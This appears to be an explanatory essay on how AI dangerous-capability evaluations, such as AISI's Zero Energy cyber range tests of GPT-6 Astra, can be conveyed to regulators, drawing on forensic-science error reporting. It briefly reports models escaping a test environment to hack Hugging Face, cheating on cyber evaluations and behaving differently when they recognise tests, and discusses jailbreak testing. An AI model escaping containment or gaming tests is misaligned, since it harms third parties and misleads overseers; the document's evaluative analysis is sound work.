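# Handing AI Evaluation Findings to Regulators Without Machine-Learning Expertise

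## Who tests AI models, who enforces the law, and where the gap lies

Evaluators test AI models and report what the models can do. Enforcers are public bodies with legal power to investigate a company, order it to change something, or penalise it. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, these are mostly different organisations, so a finding about a dangerous ability has to reach an enforcer before it has any legal effect. The enforcer is often a consumer agency, a state attorney general, a financial supervisor or a market surveillance authority (a national office that checks whether products on sale in the EU comply with EU law). Few of these bodies employ people who build or test machine-learning systems.

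On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. Suppose a lawyer at a consumer protection agency reads the announcement and must decide whether anyone has broken a law. The lawyer cannot decide that from the test result alone. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warned in the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The break-in had no victim because the network was simulated, and a company does not commit an offence merely by training a model that is good at hacking. But the result could matter a great deal if the company had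 assured customers that the model could not do this, or if it had publicly promised certain precautions at this level of ability and then failed to take them. The lawyer therefore needs facts about the company's statements and conduct, which AISI's test did not cover.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. In a cyber range, testers give the model access to a simulated network and record how far it gets. In red-teaming, people try to trick or argue the model past its safeguards. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, divides such methods into tests of the model alone, which show whether it can produce a given output, and contextual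 tests, which show whether the output would help someone with bad intentions.

Usefulness depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine and a library. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people manage a task with and without the model. A model might recite a laboratory protocol perfectly but provide no uplift, because the protocol is in textbooks. Uplift is also hard to measure because people differ. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning in which participants' own expertise made more difference to their plans than access to a language model did. The models in that study are long out of date, so its result should not be applied to current ones, but differences between participants still make uplift hard to measure.

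Whatever method they use, testers measure a proxy for the harm they are worried about. To assess whether a model could help with a biological attack, for example, they can observe whether it supplies relevant information or shortens the planning in a controlled scenario. Someone with a plan would still need to take further steps to carry out an attack.

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to get the best performance a model is capable of. They may give it a command line, more computing time, repeated attempts, or a configuration in which it does not refuse. Disabling the safeguards, as AISI did, is part of elicitation, because a model that declines to attack a network scores zero whatever its ability. A success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model that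 fails may still have it if the testers did not find the right approach.

Test scores have practical consequences when they are tied to capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or other action. Many thresholds are set out in frontier frameworks, the documents in which developers publish how they assess severe risks and what they will do at each level. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold. SecurityWeek reported OpenAI's statement that this classification requires additional safeguards before release. OpenAI wrote that rule, ran tests against it and classified its own model.

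### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models, usually before anyone else can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, observes that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. They also have a commercial interest in the results. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart test models from several companies, usually by agreement with the developer. Independent groups, including non-profits such as METR and security firms such as Irregular, also generally need the developer's cooperation to get more access than an ordinary customer has.

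All three kinds of evaluator have tested GPT-6 Astra, and their headline results look very different. In AISI's range, the model succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on the firm's Hard challenges, up from 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and no successes on the Elite ones. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. These results are compatible because AISI and Irregular measured ability, on tasks of different kinds and difficulty, while OpenAI measured how often the safeguards hold. But an enforcer who received only one of them could conclude that the model is unstoppable, middling or safe, depending on which result it was.

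### Who enforces the law, and with what staff

The EU comes closest to having both skills in one institution. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones, which the AI Act classes as models "with systemic risk" and subjects to extra duties. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before the powers took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s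 AI Office*, which reports her reply. A cybersecurity background is useful for reading a report like AISI's, but less so for judging whether the testers elicited a model's abilities properly.

Counts of the safety unit's staff vary slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the figure at 36 in late July. Days later, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion of the Office by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. If all 38 had been additions to the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising New York Times reporting from late September, still put it at about 40. That seems the safest figure to use. The workload is large for a unit of that size. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written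 when the whole Office had about 125 staff, counted well over 100 separate responsibilities and 27 "technology specialists" recruited over two hiring rounds.

National authorities in the member states also have duties under the Act, but they are in a weaker position. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a study of regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision, describes these authorities as having "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment", depending on the country.

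The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Office. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law across the economy, and state attorneys general enforce state law. In California that includes SB 53, the 2025 statute that holds large developers to their own published frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the statute provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI was arguing against copying the law nationally and had reason to stress its weak points. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful and read the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. On either reading, the attorney general's office starts from evidence that someone else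 produced.

The US Commerce Department has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

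AISI has an advantage in staff as well as money. It lists more than 100 technical staff, while The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted roughly 100 employees in total. Both figures are more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. But AISI does not enforce the law. The minister Narayan (2026) set out the government's position in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, which says that for most AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them. In practice, this work falls to existing regulators, each with its own field. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but no single body coordinates them.

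### Lacking knowledge and lacking power

In American car safety, one agency has both the laboratory and the legal authority. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. ABC News has compared this system with the state of AI testing. For AI, testing capacity and legal authority have mostly developed separately. The resulting shortages need different remedies, so it helps to consider each on its own.

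Some bodies, such as a national authority with no technical staff, have legal power but cannot interpret an evaluation. Vague legislation makes this problem worse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the AI Act makes evaluation a legal obligation without defining it technically, so providers choose the methods. There is a decent reason to leave the methods open, since they change quickly and a test named in the statute would soon be obsolete. But the enforcer must then judge whether the provider's chosen test was good enough, and an office without specialists is least able to make that judgement.

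AISI has the reverse problem. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". The institute works through voluntary cooperation, which the committee noted does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. The committee's list of ten gaps in the British framework includes the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

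An enforcer that lacks expertise can hire specialists, borrow staff from a testing institute, commission an outside expert, or insist on reports that its lawyers can follow. Narayan's answer mentions one such remedy, a government commitment to help regulators build up their capabilities. More expertise would not give AISI the power to order anything, which would take legislation. Even a body with both specialists and powers can be limited by the scope of its law, which hiring more engineers would not change. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, the incident fell into a murky area for the AI Office because the AI Act generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release.

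### From a score to a court ruling

A finding changes form several times between the test and a final ruling. It begins as a score, such as the share of runs in which the model reached its target. Someone then turns the score into a claim about what the model can do, for instance that it can break into a well-defended company network unaided. This claim may be broader than the score supports. The evaluator writes a report on the claim, which may or may not include the conditions and doubts that a reader needs. A lawyer at the agency compares the report with the legal elements of a possible violation, which are the facts the agency must establish to show that a law was broken. The agency may then issue an order, impose a fine or close the file. Its decision depends on the standard of proof, meaning how convinced it must be before it treats a fact as established. Finally, the company may seek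 judicial review, in which a court checks whether the agency acted lawfully and on adequate evidence.

A mistake at one stage passes to the next, where people are usually less able to catch it. The agency works from the evaluator's report and the judge works from the agency's file, and few people at either the agency or the court will look at the test record. If a summary omits that safeguards were disabled for the test, everyone who relies on it will be drawing conclusions about a version of the product that no customer has used.

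One mistake an enforcer can make is to act on a result that proves little. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that regulators who rely on benchmark scores assume a score is informative about the underlying ability. That link weakens when test questions have leaked into the training data, when the leading models all score near the maximum, or when someone has designed the test to favor a particular result. The paper warns about a system that wins approval on a good score while carrying risks that the score does not reveal. A score that exaggerates a dangerous ability would mislead an enforcer just as badly, by leading it to bring a case it cannot sustain.

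The enforcer can also ignore a strong result, because nobody in the office can tell it from a weak one or because they mistake honest caveats for a retraction. An enforcer could easily misread AISI's warning about safeguards in this way. The warning limits what the test shows about the public version of the model, but the finding that the model has the ability still stands, and that ability is what matters if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards.

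Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar bind for policymakers, an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society open to serious harm. An enforcer faces this bind in each case, but its premature actions are exposed more often than its failures to act. A company that receives a heavy fine on weak evidence will challenge it, and the judges will give their reasons in public. When an agency sets aside a sound warning, there is usually no decision for anyone to challenge, and the mistake may surface only if the harm occurs. An agency unsure of its technical judgment therefore has some reason to do nothing, and will probably err toward inaction.

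## What a capability test can and cannot establish

A capability test gives stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not do enough to elicit it.

After testing GPT-6 Astra, for example, Irregular wrote that the capabilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI tested the same model on a different hardened network, and the model compromised it in every completed run. Irregular's sentence is still accurate, because it describes what Irregular observed. But an enforcer who took it to mean that the model cannot attack hardened networks would have been wrong.

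Before testers count a success, they also have to read the record of what the model did. If the model reached the answer through a flaw in the test, its score is weak evidence of the ability they wanted to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A model's failure on a capability test is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability when the testers can show that their methods work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and record how often the procedure brings it out. If the procedure works nine times in ten, its failure to bring out the ability in a new model is informative. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate.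 Results also depend on how much computing an agent may use, and AISI has found that raising the cap changes the capability that a test measures.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding each time someone asks it to do a dangerous task. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, testers look for the value of p at which n straight failures would be only 5% likely:

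(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

If a model fails all 300 trials, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate. At a 1% success rate, 100,000 attempts would produce about 1,000 successes, so a model that failed every trial could still do a lot of harm once many people use it. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials with no successes.

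| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still open (95% confidence) | Successes at that rate in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | about 22,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 140 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The 95% means that if the model's success rate were above the bound, a clean record of that length would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

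How low the success rate needs to be depends on the harm. An attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked can keep trying, so even a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may be useful to them. Someone following the model's instructions for a dangerous experiment may get few attempts and have no easy way to spot a mistake.

Kaur uses this arithmetic both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, because a model with that rate would almost never get through all 520 cleanly, meaning without a harmful response. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, however, the model has a 59% chance of a clean result. For rarer harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. Suppose a model's harm rate is either at some level or half that level. Kaur calculates that if the higher level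 is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials are too few to halve the odds that it is the true rate. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the same problem as a formal hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold in advance and tests whether the results justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it. Their method lets testers stop once the evidence is clear, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the ability is absent. A 40% cut to 300,000 trials would still leave 180,000. When they applied their tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

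Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many abilities at once, since each extra test adds another chance of a false all-clear. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 abilities, a 5% error rate becomes 0.25% per test, and a clean record must be about twice as long to support the same bound.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that strict corrections can hide real risks. This seems to conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's advice only because the tests start from different assumptions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that the ability is present until the evidence rules it out, so a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe. It becomes harder to declare the model dangerous in a typical uplift study, which presumes that the model gives no extra help. An enforcer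 who reads that a study found "no significant effect" therefore needs to know what the researchers presumed. Vaccaro and colleagues would not accept that phrase as evidence of safety, and want researchers to test whether the effect falls within limits set beforehand.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. For families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.3%. This is an approximation,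 and a full analysis would model the correlation directly.

Counting trials is even harder when an expert adapts to the model. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. To run a second, the testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour.

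One skilled campaign can still provide more evidence than a long benchmark. In Kaur's example, which uses invented numbers, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

Sometimes a developer's report does not make clear what its figures measure. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. The card reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. That number matters most to users, because they receive individual responses.

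Running more trials does not fix a test that doesn't resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By the paper's measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of misuse, because most users are not attackers and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with. But unless there is reason to think a test resembles actual use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm outside the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and repeating the test will not correct for that.

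### From the test task to real harm

Even a well-measured success rate applies only to the test task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks, called proxies, that seem to need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. For example, they suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. That threshold may be reasonable for research, but it is low for an enforcement case because almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

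Cyber ranges look more realistic, but they leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. When AISI compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models earlier in 2026, it acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. These omissions may matter a good deal for GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra did clearly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

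Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift by comparing the model alone, people with the model, and people with ordinary tools such as web search. They define the uplift ratio as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model's help.

The ratio is easy for a lawyer to understand, but it doesn't show the success rate without the model. The ratio is 5 whether success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model makes a previously impossible task possible. In a small study, it could be chance. If 20 people try without the model and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% by the zero-success formula. Small studies are common in this field.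 Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found problems including inadequate sample sizes and missing control groups.

The model's contribution also depends on what else the attacker has. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a model that can write spear-phishing messages (deceptive emails aimed at a particular person) but can do nothing else. It could not attack a large company network by itself. If it also had basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines, the risk would be very different. A human attacker could supply the missing skills, so a test of the model alone may understate what the two can do together.

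A model can also make attacks more common without giving attackers any new ability. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools made attacks faster and cheaper and let attackers carry out more of them. A test that records only whether a model can complete a task would not detect this effect.

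The harm can also lag behind the warnings. In June, the intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Attacks did rise later, but this does not confirm the test results for the most advanced models, because the NCSC attributed the rise largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

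A test with the safeguards off is relevant to a stolen or jailbroken model, and a test with them on is relevant to ordinary customers' use, but some products fall in between. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives approved security users a version that refuses fewer cyber requests, and still monitors their activity.

A refusal rate is hard to translate into a level of risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 30 times would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the 93% figure is not a forecast. Still, a model that refuses more than 90% of requests may give much less protection against a persistent attacker than a reader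 would expect from that rate.

### Putting a probability on the harm

A senior official may reasonably ask how likely a model is to cause serious harm, but a success rate does not measure that. The firm Irregular gets a partial answer by grouping tasks by difficulty, plotting the success rate at each level, and finding the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. This gives a capability level, which Irregular compares with a threat model, an account of how an attack would unfold and what abilities it would require. The comparison shows whether the AI model meets the minimum requirements for some attack, but not how likely anyone is to carry one out.

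To get a probability, someone has to estimate the missing quantities. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for these estimates, and is unrelated to eliciting a model's best performance. Given a model's benchmark scores, the specialists might estimate how many groups would attempt an attack, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage would follow. An analyst then combines their answers.

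The main weakness is that experts disagree, and multiplying their estimates magnifies the disagreement. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found wide differences between experts' assessments of how much AI adds to biological threats. Suppose that an attack has five stages. An expert who gives each stage a 50% chance gets an overall chance of about 3%, while one who gives each stage 20% gets 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower. Multiplying the chances is also questionable, because a model that is good enough for one stage is more likely to be good enough for the next. With few past AI-enabled catastrophes to check against, it is hard to tell which expert is better calibrated.

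How much testing seems enough also depends on judgements made before the test. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, this regulator needs 9,204 clean trials before approving release. If experts persuaded the regulator that the initial odds of an unsafe model were only 1 to 10, the requirement would fall by half, to 4,602.

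Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on individual opinion. Researchers would use past studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to measured uplift, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a preset level. This would be much quicker than a new human study for every release, but the predictions would rest on past studies that the same paper describes as inadequate. A new model may also score higher than any model in the data, and its predicted uplift would then be a guess about a range that nobody has studied.

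Kaur lists structured expert elicitation and uplift trials among the kinds of evidence for which no one has yet calculated how much they can prove. For now, an expert estimate can help an agency decide which model to investigate first. It would be a weak basis for a penalty, especially if the agency saw only the average answer and not the range.

### The Zero Energy test

The Astra results that AISI published in December came from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it had no deliberately weak route.

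In the task described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model began on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials for it. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI set this goal but did not say how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

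GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The zero-success formula also applies to unbroken success. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The model is therefore reliable on Zero Energy. But all 12 runs used the same network, and a sample of one network provides much less evidence about how often the model would succeed against others.

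GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If it also had 12 attempts, a success rate of up to 22% could not be ruled out. According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Anyone who reports the Astra result should include at least three test conditions: the safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Zorz's account of AISI's technical report lists several more.

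| Condition of the test | How it limits the claim |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the cyber safeguards | The result shows what the models can do, and not how the public versions respond to a request |
| Nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, although automated protection was running | The result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once defenders noticed them |
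| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | The models could skip the step of compromising the outward-facing machines |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | A fully protected and updated network might have held out |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most company networks are different, with more ways in but also more to search through |
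| The goal was to recover one password hash | The test did not cover theft or damage, or how much the models would help a human attacker |

The models had no passwords, but because of the router error, AISI considers that they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. "Took control of the network from a foothold" is therefore a more accurate headline than "broke in". AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

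Other conditions may make the test understate what the models can do. For example, they had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve it.

A claim that keeps to the evidence might read: "In November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off and more initial access than AISI intended, repeatedly took control of a small, well-secured simulated network that nobody was defending." An enforcer could rely on that sentence if the report behind it states the conditions in full.

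The wording matters when someone compares the result with a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level if it meets either of two tests. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" this level, meaning that it lacked the evidence to exclude it. Zero Energy provides positive evidence that the second test is met. A developer could dispute the classification by arguing that a network with a faulty router and some protections switched off was not truly hardened. OpenAI has not made that argument.

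## How forensic science states the strength of evidence

For more than a century, courts have had to weigh technical findings they cannot check. A forensic examiner compares a fingerprint, hair or shoeprint from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect, then tells a judge and jury what the result means. The jurors cannot repeat the comparison, just as a lawyer at a consumer agency cannot rerun an AI evaluation. Examiners have made serious mistakes in explaining their findings, and anyone who writes or reads a capability report can learn from the attempts to correct those mistakes.

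In 2005 the US Congress authorised a study of the whole field. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reported the results and concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. Many methods had few peer-reviewed studies behind them. The committee still saw possible uses for these methods, because a method that is too imprecise for one question may be good enough for another. Microscopic hair analysis, for example, may reliably show some characteristics of the person a hair came from, but not who the person is.

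### What the FBI's hair examiners told juries

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner compares more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of a sample of the suspect's hair. If the hairs look alike, the examiner calls them consistent. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other people have similar-looking hair, which nobody knows. The examiner can therefore say that the suspect might be the source of the hair, but not that the suspect was the source.

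DNA tests later cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped convict. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the four organisations first agreed on what an examiner could say based on the science.

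The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement, gave the first results. Reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials (96%) in which examiners' testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and nine had already been executed. A 2018 update covering 484 cases found errors in 93% of them.

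Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes three kinds of error. Some examiners said or implied that the hair could have come only from the defendant. Others gave a probability that it was the defendant's, although they had no data to calculate it from. Some cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers, but even billions of comparisons would not show how many people have hair that looks identical.

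The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence, not the share of hair matches that were wrong. Some of those hairs may well have been the defendant's. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders cannot check the figure because the FBI has never published the review's transcripts or its coding rules.

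Cole and colleagues point out that the review found erroneous statements were 86% more common in the FBI examiners' trial testimony than in their written reports. They think the most plausible explanation is that examiners felt pressure at trial to help secure a conviction. An AI evaluator who writes a careful technical report could similarly make erroneous statements in a press release or a meeting with an agency.

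Careful wording did not solve the problem either. Cole and colleagues studied 125 exonerations in which hair evidence had contributed to the conviction. They found that state and local examiners had testified erroneously in only 39% of their cases. In the rest, the examiners had used phrases that the FBI review classed as appropriate, such as "consistent with". At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, an analyst called a hair from his shirt "consistent" with the victim's, but conceded that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". The jury convicted him, and he was later exonerated.

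Cole and colleagues conclude that such testimony was just as damaging as the erroneous kind. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they studied only wrongful convictions and so could not compare how often each kind of wording persuaded a jury. But they do show that an accurate phrase can mislead if it doesn't convey how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical cyber level has this weakness, because it would be true whether the chance was 2% or 90%.

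### Measuring error first

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), proposes two requirements for forensic evidence, which correspond to parts of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner used the method reliably in the case at hand and claimed no more than the studies support.

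How scientists establish foundational validity depends on how much human judgement the method involves. If a method is objective, like the analysis of DNA from one person, they can test each step separately. In a subjective method, such as fingerprint comparison, the important steps happen in the examiner's head, so PCAST called for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples and researchers who know the right answers count the mistakes. PCAST said that neither experience nor professional certification could replace these studies.

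Very few suitable studies existed in 2016, and PCAST relied on three to estimate false-positive rates, which measure how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources.

| Study | Best estimate of false positives | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI study | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

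The two fingerprint estimates differ by a factor of 25, and PCAST acknowledged that problems with particular studies may explain some of the gap. It still judged fingerprint analysis to be foundationally valid, provided that examiners report the error rates. Firearms analysis did not meet that standard because PCAST wanted more than one properly designed study, so that a second group could confirm the result. False-positive rates for bitemark analysis were typically above 10%, and examiners could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

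PCAST also limited its approval to the conditions that researchers had tested. For instance, studies supported some computer methods for interpreting mixed DNA when the mixture came from three people and the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. An examiner with a five-person mixture could not rely on those studies.

Prosecutors and examiners objected strongly. The National District Attorneys Association argued that PCAST had disregarded a large body of research and intruded on decisions that belong to judges. The FBI said that PCAST had overlooked published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt the report's recommendations on admissibility. PCAST (2017) responded with an addendum that still insisted on empirical testing. The complaint about judges seems weak, since the original report expressly left admissibility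 to the courts. The harder disagreement was over whether long practice and training can show that a method works. PCAST had the better argument here, because an examiner who never learns the true source of a sample can repeat the same mistake for decades.

There was also a dispute about which number to report. PCAST favoured the upper bound, which allows for chance in a limited sample, but readers can easily mistake it for the error rate itself. The National Association of Attorneys General, whose members would be among the enforcers in AI cases, wrote in a summary that PCAST wanted jurors to hear of error rates "as high as 1/18". That is accurate, but someone who remembers only that figure will think fingerprint evidence is much weaker than the FBI study suggests. Reporting both the estimate and the upper bound avoids this.

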